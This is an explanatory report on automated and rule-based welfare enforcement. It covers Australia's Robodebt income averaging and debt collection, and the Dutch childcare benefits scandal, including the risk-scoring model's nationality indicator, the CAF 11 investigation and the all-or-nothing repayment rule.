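The software added the ten per cent recovery fee if the recipient had not responded, or if they answered "no" when the portal asked whether personal factors had affected their ability to declare their income correctly. Recipients saw this question before they knew they had a debt. Someone who believed they had reported everything properly would naturally answer "no", and the software would then add the fee.

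Until August 2016, DHS's first letters did not mention that people with a reasonable excuse were exempt from the fee. Its reminders and debt notices still left this out after that. The Royal Commission also found no sign that anyone had considered the grounds for charging the fee.

DHS collected debts differently from current and former recipients. Current recipients had 28 days from the notice to agree a repayment plan, after which DHS automatically withheld part of their payments. If former recipients did not arrange repayment, DHS passed their debts to private collection agencies. Ms G's debt went to an agency automatically on 2 December 2016, although she had emailed DHS in November to ask for an explanation.

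DHS could also issue a garnishee notice, which orders someone who holds a debtor's money to pay it to the government. It sent these notices to banks, and to the tax office to seize refunds. Staff prepared some by hand, but computers generated the vast majority. The government could also bar people with unpaid debts from leaving the country, and some people told the Royal Commission that this threat had affected how they responded.

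Collectors often pursued debts before officers had corrected them. Ms C, who had combined study with several casual jobs, requested a reassessment on 2 November 2016. On 9 December a collection agency demanded immediate payment of $4,386.09, and she eventually agreed to pay $500 up front and $80 a week. In January an officer recalculated the debt as $507.55, which the upfront payment alone would almost have covered.

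### Fixed rules, not machine learning

The consultancy Deloitte examined the technology for the Royal Commission. Deloitte's *Robodebt Process Maps* trace how data passed between DHS and the tax office and how DHS used it to raise debts. The Commission published Deloitte's accompanying study, *Use of data and automation in the Robodebt Scheme*, in March 2023.

The process was a chain of conventional computing steps, which the Commission's report called a system of business rules. A business rule is an instruction that people write in advance, such as "if the recipient has not replied by the deadline, average the employer's total". Despite its name, the fuzzy logic that compared employers' names also consisted of rules. A machine-learning system instead derives at least part of its method from examples, such as past cases.

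iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission describing the system as "extremely rigid", because the rules stayed in place until someone changed them. Correcting one debt therefore did not prevent the same error in other people's debts. After DHS accepted that Ms H had left her job in November 2010, the software kept averaging other people's pay over employment periods that their employers had recorded wrongly.

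One advantage of fixed rules is that people can inspect them. Glenn's office inspected the OCI's rules and concluded that it could calculate a debt accurately if it had correct earnings for every fortnight. This was probably true, apart from the programming faults, but DHS had built the process knowing that most people would not supply those earnings.

### The four versions

Robodebt began with pilots covering 2,600 people in 2015. The first full version, the PAYG Manual Intervention Process, started on 1 July that year. Compliance officers still handled each file and spoke to recipients who called, but they no longer contacted employers or sent legal notices requiring information. If a recipient did not respond within 21 days, the officer averaged the tax data by hand. DHS therefore changed how it treated missing evidence a year before it automated the process.

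The OCI replaced the phone call with the portal and used software to do the calculation an officer had previously done. DHS released it to about 1,000 people from July 2016 and began the full rollout in September. It had still not properly evaluated the pilot or the manual version, or tested the portal's screens on users.

Under the older check, officers reviewed about 385 files a week. The manual version's 100,000 files would average about 1,900 a week over a year. From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 notifications a week, equal to the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. It planned 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, and by the end of December it had sent OCI debt notices to 126,571 people.

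After a wave of complaints, DHS paused the OCI in January 2017 to make improvements. The revised version, Employment Income Confirmation, dealt with many of the practical faults:

- The first letter went by registered post and included a phone number and an access code, so recipients no longer needed a myGov account.
- Recipients had 28 days from the day they received the letter, and could use bank statements if they had no payslips.
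- If somebody disputed the employer's figures or dates, a compliance officer took over.
- DHS tried to phone people who had not finished the review after a second reminder.

Glenn's report is inconsistent about the recovery fee. According to one passage, DHS had stopped charging it automatically to people who made no contact, but according to another, the charge was still automatic if DHS had asked for an excuse and received none. DHS certainly continued to use averaging. If a recipient did not accept the provisional result within 14 days, DHS could still apply the tax data to their record.

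DHS also agreed to carry out Glenn's eight recommendations. One was to obtain employer or bank records for people who had tried and failed to get them, which partly restored the older practice. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019), by then Michael Manthorpe, reported "significant progress" on these changes. But none of the recommendations required DHS to stop averaging, and averaging remained the fallback in the last version, Check and Update Past Income, until November 2019.

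The improvements also brought back the need for staff, which the design was meant to remove. The Royal Commission called the online component "an abject failure", and DHS had to bring in many short-term and labour-hire workers to deal with enquiries. DHS had also overestimated the number of debts and their average size, and it became clear that the scheme would never reach its forecast savings.

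## How the Dutch risk model chose which claims to check

Unlike Robodebt's software, the Dutch risk classification model only selected applications for review. Each month from April 2013 to November 2019, it ranked applications for childcare and rent benefit by their estimated chance of being incorrect, and caseworkers checked those ranked highest.

The fullest official description of the model is the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter that the finance ministry sent to parliament on 26 November 2021. The day after Amnesty International released its report, Renske Leijten, an opposition MP, had asked the ministry to publish the model. The ministry replied that it could not turn the software into a readable document, but it attached more than seventy other papers, mostly work instructions and descriptions of data sources.

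### From an application to a score

The Benefits office's computer system drafted a decision for each application from details such as income, household and childcare hours. Once a month, just before the office turned these drafts into formal decisions and paid the advances, it ran them through the model, which gave each one a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2.

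Staff built the model in 2013 from applications that officials had already checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. They proposed indicators that might separate the two groups, and the software tested whether each one was statistically linked to errors. For example, errors might be more common when the family lived a long way from the nursery. The software would find the distance at which the difference appeared, say 10 kilometres, and raise the risk score of families who lived farther away. Indicators that separated correct from incorrect applications more clearly got more weight. Features typical of correct applications lowered the score.

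The model used a few dozen indicators. For childcare benefit, they included the type of childcare, the distance to it, income, existing benefit debts, the applicant's age, the number of children and whether the applicant had a partner. The part of the bill that parents paid themselves often had a large effect, because officials had found more errors where this contribution was small. Since the poorest families had the largest share of their costs covered, a small contribution was also a sign of low income.

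The effect of one indicator could depend on another. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a second letter dated 8 December, gives the example of an address with two registered residents, who might be a parent and child, which is normal for a childcare claim, or two adults, which is odd. The model therefore combined the number of residents with the number of children. The ministry said these interactions made it impossible to state how much any single indicator had contributed to the scores over time. It also acknowledged that the model found correlations and that nobody had first established what caused the errors.

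In 2012 the office used an older model, called High Risk 60+, to clear a backlog of final settlements for childcare benefit. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2024), this model gave points for fixed risk categories, closed low-scoring files automatically and sent the rest to staff. It did not learn from examples, but its rules inspired the later model's indicators.

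Official accounts differ on how high a score had to be to trigger a check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), includes a statement that caseworkers received the 100 highest-scoring applications. The Benefits office said that in principle it checked every application scoring above 0.8, then the highest-scoring ones below that. The finance ministry said the number depended on how many caseworkers were available. One hundred cannot have been the usual monthly total, because the office selected 26,054 childcare applications over the model's lifetime, an average of more than 300 a month.

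### What the caseworker was told

Caseworkers did not know an application's risk score or the reason for it. They checked whether the application met the legal requirements, for example whether the parents worked enough hours, used a registered provider and paid their own share. If something seemed wrong, they asked the parents for documents.

Hiding the score prevented caseworkers from treating 0.93 as evidence against a parent. But they still knew that someone or something had selected the file, and they could not tell the parent what had looked suspicious. If the model had selected a family for living 12 kilometres from the nursery, the parent had no chance to explain that a grandmother lived next door to the nursery. Caseworkers would also have struggled to notice that an indicator was producing bad selections, since they never saw how the indicators affected selection.

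New applicants whose claims were selected could wait up to a few months for their first payment, and the Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that this could put them in financial difficulty. People already on benefit kept receiving the old amount but had to wait for any increase they had asked for. These delays were more limited than the immediate suspension of benefits that Amnesty International described, although the effect on a new applicant with a nursery bill to pay might have been the same.

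*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the Benefits office of what happened to people the model had selected, reports that caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases after the check. This percentage is not a reliable measure of how often parents had claimed too much, or of how well the model found errors, because the office interpreted the rules very strictly until late 2019, and a missing document could be enough for a correction.

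A parliamentary inquiry that reported in 2024 found that the model was originally meant to find applications likely to contain errors, but that in practice officials confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud.

### Dutch citizenship as a risk indicator

One indicator was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Anyone with Dutch nationality counted as a "yes", including people who also had another nationality. Everyone else counted as a "no", which raised the risk score. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. Citizenship alone could not produce a high score, but it could push an application up the ranking if other indicators had already raised its score.

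The Dutch Ministry of Finance gave two reasons for including the nationality indicator. The Bulgarian fraud was in the news while staff were building the model, and staff had found that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms and made more mistakes. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013. After hearing the office's explanation, the deputy concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect.

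The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, began investigating after a tip-off in April 2017. That July, the tax administration told it that nationality was not a selection criterion. The director of the Benefits office corrected that statement in April 2019, when investigators visited, interviewed staff and inspected the computer systems. The authority also obtained eight scorecards from March 2016 to April 2019, which list the points for each indicator. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two values for nationality differed by nine points.

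Citizenship was also a poor proxy for the legal requirement. A foreign parent needed lawful residence, which an EU citizen had after registering with a Dutch municipality. The authority found no indicator in the model for either lawful residence or registration. A Swedish mother who met every condition would therefore get a higher risk score than a Dutch mother with an otherwise identical application.

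The authority concluded that using nationality in the model was unlawful because a less intrusive method was available, and discriminatory because the difference in treatment had no objective justification. It also found that the office had broken the law by keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and by using applicants' nationality when looking for organised fraud. The authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million, according to the IT news outlet Computable. It found that the model did not score people on dual nationality, although accounts of the fine sometimes suggest that it did.

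The investigation was strong on how the office used nationality, but it covered only childcare benefit and did not establish how many people would not have been checked without the indicator. The tax administration said it had used the indicator since 2013, but the authority could confirm its use only from March 2016 onward because nobody had documented the model's earlier training.

In its 2021 report, Amnesty International went further and called the model racial profiling. It argued that the indicator was based on the assumption that people of certain nationalities were more likely to commit fraud. Its researchers relied on the authority's findings, government papers, parliamentary debates and correspondence with the Dutch government, and did not test the model themselves.

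Racial profiling is harder to prove than discrimination by nationality, because a Dutch citizen of Moroccan descent scored the same on this indicator as any other Dutch citizen, while a white British parent was scored as a higher risk. But the connection with the Bulgarian fraud supports Amnesty's argument that officials were generalising from a few criminals to foreigners as a whole. The authority's finding of discrimination does not depend on whether this was racial profiling.

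The office removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019, because the indicator had lost its predictive value. The monthly runs ended in November 2019 because the office needed its caseworkers for a backlog of objections and complaints. Management formally stopped the model in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law. The office did not approve the required assessment of the model's privacy risks until March 2021.

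### How past enforcement fed back into the scores

The office called the model self-learning because staff regularly retrained it on new examples. Many of these came from applications that the model had selected, so a caseworker's decision on one family could later affect the scores of similar families.

A model like this can become biased if caseworkers judge some people more strictly than others, or if they mark a claim "incorrect" because somebody failed to answer a letter. Checking one group more often does not necessarily bias it. If caseworkers judge every file accurately, more checks produce more examples from that group but not a higher error rate.

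Suppose 100 families on an internal watch list include 10 who have made a real error. Caseworkers ask all 100 for a full year of contracts, invoices and bank statements, and 20 others cannot find every page, so the office records 30 applications as incorrect. In another group of 100 families, also with 10 real errors, caseworkers ask for a single document and record 12 as incorrect. The software then associates errors with traits the watch-list families share, perhaps low incomes or long journeys to the nursery. It selects more families with those traits, caseworkers ask them for a full year of documents too, and the new results seem to confirm the risk scores.

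The numbers are invented, but the Ministerie van Financiën described each part of this process in its December letter. Staff first trained the model partly on cases from the forerunner of the tax administration's fraud blacklist. Later training included decisions about people on a surveillance list. Caseworkers chose whether to ask for a few documents or for complete evidence over a longer period. They could mark a whole application as unjustified because the parents had not paid a small part of their contribution.

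The 2024 study shows how easily missing paperwork could have entered the training data. Its sample included 600 childcare applications selected by the model. The office had written to ask for information in 448 of them, and in 221 of those it received no reply or an incomplete one. It sent a reminder in only 71 cases. The researchers sampled equal numbers of different outcomes, so these figures are not rates for all selected applicants. But they show that officials often decided without a full answer and without asking again.

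Retraining could also correct mistakes. Staff sometimes added randomly chosen applications, which gave the model examples it had not selected itself. The citizenship indicator lost weight as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, although it took more than five years to disappear from the childcare model. This decline is evidence that feedback did not strengthen every initial bias. It is probably impossible to reconstruct how much feedback distorted the other indicators, because their weights and thresholds kept changing and the early training was not documented.

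The office evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the money it brought in. The Ministry of Finance conceded that staff had not thought enough about the model's purpose or the overall pattern of people it selected. A proper review of that pattern came only in late 2019, at the request of an outside committee.

### Low incomes among the highest scores

The committee, led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner, was advising the government on the benefits system. The office took the 1,000 highest childcare scores from an arbitrary month in 2019 and looked at who the applicants were for the committee. Leijten told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in November 2021 that 82.3 per cent had incomes below €20,000. The ministry specified in its letter that this was family income. Single parents, city residents, people without Dutch nationality and families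 with several children in childcare for many hours were also over-represented.

Income was itself an indicator. The magazine LINDA., reporting the ministry's answers to journalists, said that the model had used low income, with varying thresholds, since at least March 2016, and that a higher income reduced the score. Leijten asked how the tax administration could then say that income had decided only a small part of the selection. The model could have used income and still given it a small role, because other indicators are also correlated with income. A single parent with a small personal contribution may get a high score even if the income indicator adds little.

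People without Dutch nationality were still over-represented in the office's 2019 snapshot, taken after it had removed the citizenship indicator from the childcare model. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) later pointed to another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, which staff had included to estimate how long someone had been in the Netherlands. Someone who immigrated at 30 has a much newer number than someone of the same age who was born there.

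The 82.3 per cent figure covers only one month and does not compare the 1,000 applicants with all childcare benefit recipients. Some overrepresentation of poor families was to be expected because they receive the largest benefits. The figure also describes applicants with high scores, not all of whom were checked. The office skipped applications in which nothing had changed, those it had recently checked and those already under objection.

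The ministry's 2022 analysis addressed most of this. It compared about 79,000 people whom caseworkers had checked after selection between 2014 and 2019 with everyone receiving the benefits at the time. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were again over-represented. The analysis still could not isolate the effect of any one indicator. Most of the people selected scored high on several indicators, so they would probably have stayed in the highest-risk group if one characteristic had been different.

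### The FSV blacklist

The tax administration also kept a fraud register, the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* (FSV), which was separate from the model and listed about 270,000 people. The administration switched the register off in February 2020. In 2022, the data protection authority fined the administration €3.7 million over the register, on top of the earlier fine over nationality.

At the Benefits office, tips and other signals of possible fraud went to a central reporting point, where an employee chose which ones to enter on the list. An entry recorded a suspicion about a person and was often the starting point for an investigation.

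About half of the people in FSV were also put on the surveillance list, and the Dutch Ministry of Finance could not explain why staff had added some and not others. For a long time afterwards, every application or change from a person on that list went to a caseworker. A parent who reported one extra day of nursery could therefore be asked for new evidence and again risk losing the benefit over a missing document.

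A listing in FSV could also affect repayment. People who could not repay a debt in standard instalments could ask for a plan based on what they could afford. The office refused these plans to anyone it labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence (*opzet/grove schuld*, or O/GS), and the resulting repayments could push a family below the subsistence level. Officials often applied this label without enough evidence, or simply because the debt was above a certain amount. While assessing requests for these plans, fraud staff sometimes also decided to put the person in FSV.

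Selection by the model did not automatically lead to either label. According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, the office entered people in FSV within a year in 28 of 1,200 sampled cases selected by the model, and in 34 of 1,200 selected in other ways. The O/GS label was more common, following 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare selections (about 12 per cent) but less than 1 per cent of the rent selections. Childcare debts may have received the label more often because they were larger.

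### How many victims the model selected

No one knows what share of the affected families got into trouble because the model selected them, although many accounts blame it for the whole scandal. Amnesty International called the model a "small but important" aspect of the affair and did not claim that it had caused all the harm.

The closest official figure, from January 2024, is that about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model had selected were also recognised victims of the childcare benefits scandal. By the end of 2025 there were 43,753 recognised victims, according to the government's answers to parliamentary questions in *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The 5,500 are equal to about one in eight of the later total.

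That is only a rough guide. The overlap will have grown as the authorities recognised more victims, although even if it doubled, it would be only about a quarter of the total. The 5,500 also includes people selected for checks on their rent benefit. And a family may appear in both groups even if the model did not cause its problems, for instance if the model selected it in 2015 but the ruinous repayment demand concerned 2012.

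Other routes to a check did not need the model:

- In a CAF investigation, officials could check all the families using a suspect childcare agency.
- Under a rule called "High benefit, high risk", the office checked claims above a set annual amount.
- Caseworkers could flag someone so that every later application or change went to manual review.
- Themed checks looked for specific problems, such as recipients who had moved in with a partner but not updated their claim.

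In a 2019 debate in the Dutch House of Representatives, the government said there were about 170 CAF cases, involving some 9,000 benefit recipients. The 9,000 figure is not directly comparable with the 5,500, because it counts people under investigation rather than recognised victims, and the same family could be in both groups.

The routes also overlapped. In December 2021 the finance ministry told parliament that CAF investigations had not used the model, but the tax administration had already told the data protection authority that investigators sometimes looked up risk scores to see whether a tip involved many high-risk applications. The ministry corrected its statement in April 2022. It also disclosed that officials had used the scores to choose addresses for joint inspections and in work on terrorist financing. The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers concluded in 2023 that sharing scores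 with the partnerships that did this work had not directly led the office to correct or stop benefits.

To judge the model's influence another way, the 2024 study compared 600 childcare applications selected by the model with 600 selected under the "High benefit, high risk" rule. Excluding applicants chosen because they were already recognised victims, 146 of 500 applicants in the model's sample had victim status, compared with 145 of 500 in the other. Caseworkers handled the two samples similarly, but they flagged 233 of the model's 600 applications for future manual review, compared with 186 of the other 600.

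The Benefits office ran this study itself, supervised by two outside professors, and did not examine whether the individual decisions were right. It found no sign that families the model selected for a high score were treated more harshly than families the simpler rule selected for a large benefit. Both groups faced the same demands for proof.

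## How a Dutch check ended in repayment of the whole benefit

When the risk model selected parents who were already on benefit, they normally kept their existing payments while a caseworker checked the claim. In a CAF investigation, the Benefits office could stop payments before anyone had looked at the family's papers. In both cases, one missing invoice could cost parents a whole year's benefit, because the office applied the same strict reading of the law to everyone.

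### Pursuing agencies through their clients

The tax administration set up the *Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators* (CAF), or joint team for tackling facilitators, in the summer of 2013. Facilitators were people or businesses that organised large-scale fraud. In childcare, suspicion often fell on childminding agencies, which match parents with childminders, supervise the care and pass on the parents' payments.

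Agencies drew their income from their clients' benefits. According to the Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee's *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a project at the Ministry of Social Affairs in late 2013 was meant to deprive badly run agencies of that income by having the Benefits office stop paying parents whose records contained errors. The proposal called these clients "parents committing fraud". It also stated that most agencies had inaccuracies in their contracts or timesheets, so a great many ordinary parents could have fitted the description.

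The office also had a financial reason to find errors. It received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by awarding fewer benefits incorrectly.

### The families in CAF 11

The first well-documented investigation is CAF 11, code-named Hawaii. The fullest account is *Omzien in verwondering* (2019), the interim report of the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, an advisory committee led by Piet Hein Donner. The committee's task was to advise on a remedy, so it took most of its figures from the Benefits office and warned that some might change.

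CAF 11 concerned the clients of a childminding agency. Speakers in a 2019 debate in the Tweede Kamer said the agency was in Eindhoven. After municipal health services raised concerns, inspectors visited the agency and 16 childminders and checked the papers of about ten parents. They found childminders without contracts or invoices, homes where there were usually no children, and timesheets that recorded care on 29 February in a non-leap year.

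These were good reasons to look further. But in the spring of 2014 the CAF passed the case to the Benefits office and advised it to check all 302 parents who were clients of the agency. They had 790 annual benefits between them for 2012, 2013 and 2014. The inspectors had seen the papers of about 3 per cent of these parents.

The table shows who or what made the decision at each step that followed.

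| Step | What happened | Type of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Officials chose all the agency's clients | Group decision |
| Stopping payment | Officials ordered a stop for nearly everyone on benefit in 2014 | Group decision, carried out in the only way the software allowed |
| Checking documents | Caseworkers searched each file for defects | Individual judgement, under a group instruction |
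| Setting the benefit to zero | Caseworkers applied the all-or-nothing rule to the defects | Individual finding with a fixed consequence |
| Standard repayment plan | The debt notice offered monthly instalments | Automated |
| Affordable repayment plan | Officials looked for intent or gross negligence | Individual judgement, often on thin evidence |
| Collection | Software restarted collection after a pause | Largely automated |

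### Stopping the payments first

The Benefits office's representative in the CAF filled in an order form. It listed the documents to demand and stated whether to stop payments, and from what date. Staff then wrote to almost all the parents, mostly in July 2014. The advisory committee described this mailing as virtually "automatic", although people had decided to skip the individual assessment.

About two thirds of the parents had to bring their documents to a tax office in person, in the middle of the summer holidays. They learned which documents to bring only when the office confirmed the appointment, and even then the list was not always specific. The others had to post theirs. The same letter told parents who were receiving benefit for 2014 that they would get no more until the office had assessed their claim. The stop affected 244 parents. *Omzien in verwondering 2*, the final report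 of the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, dates it to September 2014 and describes it as contrary to the law.

Article 23 of the general law on income-dependent benefits allowed the office to suspend an advance it suspected was wrong. But officials had to base the suspicion on the circumstances of the particular case, and nobody had examined those. The office's software also had no function for suspending payments. Staff instead used a "soft stop", their term for using the power to revise an advance to lower it for the whole year to roughly what the family had already received.

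Because of a gap in the software, a pause in payment became a decision against the parent. A suspension would have left the claim intact. For example, a family might have an advance of €12,000 for the year, paid at €1,000 a month. If the office suspends payment after June, the family is still due the other €6,000 once its papers prove to be in order. If the office instead lowers the advance to €6,000, the family owes nothing yet, but it now has a formal decision that its benefit has ended.

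A later court ruling describes how one mother lost her benefit for the whole year. The office wrote to her on 15 July 2014, and she went to the tax office in Eindhoven six days later. On 21 August the office lowered her advance to €7,112, for the period up to the end of that month. In October it told her that she had not given enough proof that she had paid for all the hours of care. In November it set her benefit for the year to zero and reclaimed €7,111. The demand for repayment was dated three days before the decision that created the debt.

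Stopping the benefit could also cause the unpaid bills the office was looking for. Parents had until two months after the end of the year to pay their childcare bills, but the office decided nearly all the 2014 cases before the year was over. One mother had paid every bill on time until the benefit stopped, then fell €1,556 behind because she no longer received the money for them. The office held this against her, and she had to go to the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, to have the decision overturned.

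Getting the benefit again could also be difficult, because about a third of the CAF 11 parents were on lists that sent any new application to a caseworker before the office would pay.

### Looking for something wrong

Caseworkers now had contracts, timesheets, invoices and bank statements for up to three years per family. According to the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, their instructions were based on the assumption that something had to be wrong and that they only had to show it. A senior colleague reviewed the file again if a caseworker found nothing, but there was no comparable review if the caseworker found a defect, so the extra check could not correct a mistaken finding against a parent.

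The office also did not ask for missing documents, because staff feared that parents would fabricate them. An incomplete file led straight to a rejection. Some files were incomplete because the office had made mistakes when scanning the papers.

Caseworkers did find real problems, such as unpaid bills and childminders who returned the parents' payments. But a very large share of the defects were missing signatures, missing proof of payment and sums that did not quite match. An internal evaluation in early 2016 found that staff had mainly looked for grounds to reject each claim, and that those grounds followed no pattern. The lack of a pattern is hard to reconcile with a suspicion of organised fraud, which ought to have left similar traces in many files.

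Only about ten of the 248 claims for 2014 and ten of the 292 for 2013 continued unchanged. More of the 2012 claims did, because the office had already made final decisions on some of them.

The office could easily reopen earlier years because it was slow to settle them. The law gave parents some protection once the office had settled a year, but settlement often took years. Until then, the office could lower that year's advance at any time up to five years afterwards.

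Parents filed 471 objections, against about three quarters of the reductions. The staff who handled them at first used rules of thumb, one of which was that they could probably award almost nothing. A later guide was more systematic and in places just as harsh. Under it, if the contract rate was €6.50 an hour and the invoice charged €5.90, the care had not taken place under the contract and the parent had no right to benefit, even though the parent had paid less than agreed.

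Even so, the office revised its decision in 235 cases, half the total. The committee thought the zeal of the original campaign had faded during the long delays. The office took 420 days to deal with the first half of the objections, and the slowest took 1,105 days. In 156 of the 235 cases, the parent still owed money afterwards, an average of €5,233.

### The assumption that 80 per cent were at fault

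Senior tax officials knew that a group approach would hit innocent parents. They assumed that about 80 per cent of the clients in such a group were in the wrong and 20 per cent were not. In 2015 they listed this "dilemma" as an action point to raise with politicians. The item stayed on the list for a long time and then disappeared. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee found no evidence of what had happened to it, and no figures to support the 80 per cent assumption.

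In the first results of CAF 11, caseworkers had reduced or cancelled about 97 per cent of the 2013 claims, a higher share than the estimate. That share depended on how closely they checked and how small an error could fail a claim. They counted a parent who had lost one signature as wrong in the same way as a parent who had invented the childcare. Almost any group of families checked this way would have seemed to confirm the assumption.

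The tax administration found no evidence of fraud at the agency and closed its file in February 2015 without criminal steps. By then it had reduced most of the parents' benefits, and it continued to do so. The advisory committee concluded in 2019 that "institutional bias" had shaped the whole operation, and that officials had suspected these parents because they were in the CAF 11 file, regardless of what they had done themselves.

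By Christmas Eve 2019, 280 of 287 CAF 11 parents had received compensation. The committee had designed the scheme to exclude cases of serious irregularity, so few of the parents can have been in that category. The other parents' claims were not necessarily faultless, because those with smaller errors also qualified. The government told the Tweede Kamer in 2019 that some claims in CAF cases had been wrong, but that in very many others, a longer and better review had found far more in order than officials had supposed.

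CAF 11 was not an isolated case. In its final report, the committee recommended examining 22 more files to find out whether the office had been similarly biased against another 1,800 parents, according to the tax news service Nextens.

### The all-or-nothing rule

Caseworkers in CAF 11 checked claims more closely than usual, but they applied the usual rules. Any parent whose claim was checked could lose a year's benefit over a small defect. The office derived this result from two laws, in two steps.

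The first step concerned entitlement. Article 1.7 of the Childcare Act bases the amount of benefit on the costs of care, and article 18 of the general benefits law requires claimants to supply the information needed to assess their claim. The office and the courts read the two articles together as requiring parents to prove they had paid the full cost due for the year. On this reading, if parents could not prove it, the care had not taken place on the agreed terms, and they had no right to benefit even for the part they had provably paid.

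The second step was recovery under Article 26 of the general benefits law, which provides that when a revision leaves an amount to reclaim, the recipient owes all of it. The office and the courts took this to rule out any reduction, however severe the consequences for the family.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €15,000. The benefit covers 80 per cent, so the office pays €12,000 in advances and the parents pay €3,000 themselves. When the office checks, the parents can prove payments of €14,500.

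| | Proportional rule | All-or-nothing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit due | 80% of €14,500 = €11,600 | €0 |
| Advances received | €12,000 | €12,000 |
| Amount reclaimed | €400 | €12,000 |
| What the parents end up paying for the year's care | €2,900 | €14,500 |

The figures in the last row apply if the parents really had left €500 unpaid. If they had paid it and lost the receipt, each figure would be €500 higher.

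The all-or-nothing rule makes the debt 30 times as large, and the size of the debt no longer depends on the size of the mistake. If the parents could prove only €13,000, they would owe €1,600 under a proportional rule but still €12,000 under the all-or-nothing rule. In late 2014, tax officials proposed a third method, reclaiming only the share that parents had failed to pay. In this example that would be €500.

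Nearly all the debt in the example comes from the first step. Article 26 requires repayment "in full", but if the office had set the benefit at €11,600, the full amount would have been €400. The reading of article 26 mattered because it removed the last chance to reduce the inflated debt.

In a real case much like the example, the Council of State ruled in 2016 on a parent who had used €9,589.20 worth of childcare in 2009 and lacked proof of payment for the last €296.20. It held that the office could not take into account the costs that the parent had proved paying. The office overlooked what it called rounding differences, but in 2018 the Council refused to treat a gap of €190.21 on a bill of more than €17,000 as one, because the advances had exceeded the total costs.

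Defects that had nothing to do with money, such as a missing payslip for one month, a faulty timesheet for one week or an unsigned contract, could also easily reduce the whole year's benefit to zero. The law did not literally require the signatures. According to the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, the office set the benefit to zero for about 2,800 parents a year, who had to repay an average of €5,400. These cases made up only about 1 per cent of childcare benefit recoveries. Most of the others were presumably ordinary corrections to advance payments.

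In 2009 the office asked the State Advocate, the lawyer who advises the Dutch government, whether it could set the benefit to zero when parents had not paid their own share. The State Advocate replied that the office could set a lower benefit instead and should judge each case on its merits, and considered the strict reading no more than "arguable". The office adopted the strict reading anyway, because it believed it was dealing with fraudsters, and then defended it in court. When the judges accepted it, the office extended it to parents who had only made administrative errors.

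Parliament had not asked for such a rule, but the law it passed could be read as imposing one. In a speech presenting *Blind voor mens en recht*, the report of the 2024 parliamentary inquiry, inquiry chair van Nispen (2024) criticised the legislature for leaving the meaning of article 26 unclear. Lawmakers had also left out a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The Council of State abandoned the strict reading in October 2019.

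### Intent or gross negligence

Parents had six weeks to repay, though the debt notice automatically offered everyone 24 equal monthly instalments instead. A family with a €12,000 debt would pay €500 a month, and it may also have lost the benefit it needed to keep paying for childcare.

Parents on a personal plan paid only what they could afford. After 24 months the office stopped actively collecting the rest, though for three more years it could still deduct it from benefit arrears and tax refunds. If an official decided that a family could afford €75 a month (an invented figure), the family would pay €1,800 of the €12,000 over two years, leaving €10,200 that the office would no longer actively collect.

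Parents labelled with "intent or gross negligence" could not use this route. They had to pay the full €500 a month, and the office generally never gave up collecting. Debt counselling services, which treated the label as a sign of fraud, could also refuse to help them.

The office considered the label only for debts above a threshold, which was €1,500 until 2017 and €10,000 afterwards. In the worked example, a proportional debt of €400 would have been below both thresholds, but the all-or-nothing rule raised the debt to €12,000, which was above both and so exposed the parents to the accusation.

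An official was still supposed to judge what the parent had done, since crossing the threshold proved nothing by itself. Officials could infer intent or gross negligence from a failure to supply information, and they often did so when a parent had been late in reporting that childcare had ended. In CAF 11, caseworkers had deliberately not asked for missing papers, yet those gaps could later count as a sign of bad faith. In many cases no second official looked at the decision. According to 2019 memos to the junior finance minister, the office had turned down about two thirds of requests for personal plans because of the label.

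A memo from February 2016 proposed giving the label by default, without verification, to anyone who had to repay more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, so that the office could quickly clear 7,000 requests for personal plans. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee could not establish what came of the proposal, so it is unclear whether the memo explains why officials labelled some people simply because of the size of their debt.

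Between 2012 and 2019, some 25,000 to 35,000 people received the label. The government later checked a random sample and found the label unjustified in 94 per cent of cases by the standards of 2020. The office could therefore seldom justify one of the most damaging decisions it made about a family. The 94 per cent includes cases where officials had not properly recorded their reasons or had never told the parents what they were, so it does not show that all these parents acted in good faith.

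### Collecting the debt

If parents missed an instalment, the office sent a reminder and then an enforcement order. It first deducted the debt from their other benefits and tax refunds. If that was not enough, it could seize wages, a car or a house. The law protects a minimum income from creditors, but parents had to apply for that protection. If deductions had taken them below the minimum, the office reversed only the most recent deduction.

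An objection was supposed to put collection on hold, but the software restarted it after six months unless someone was monitoring the case. By then the office had decided only 118 of the 471 objections in CAF 11. Parents could therefore face collection again while still waiting to hear whether they owed anything. This led to wrongful deductions and wage seizures, and the wrongful sale of a car. The office did not correct all of these mistakes.

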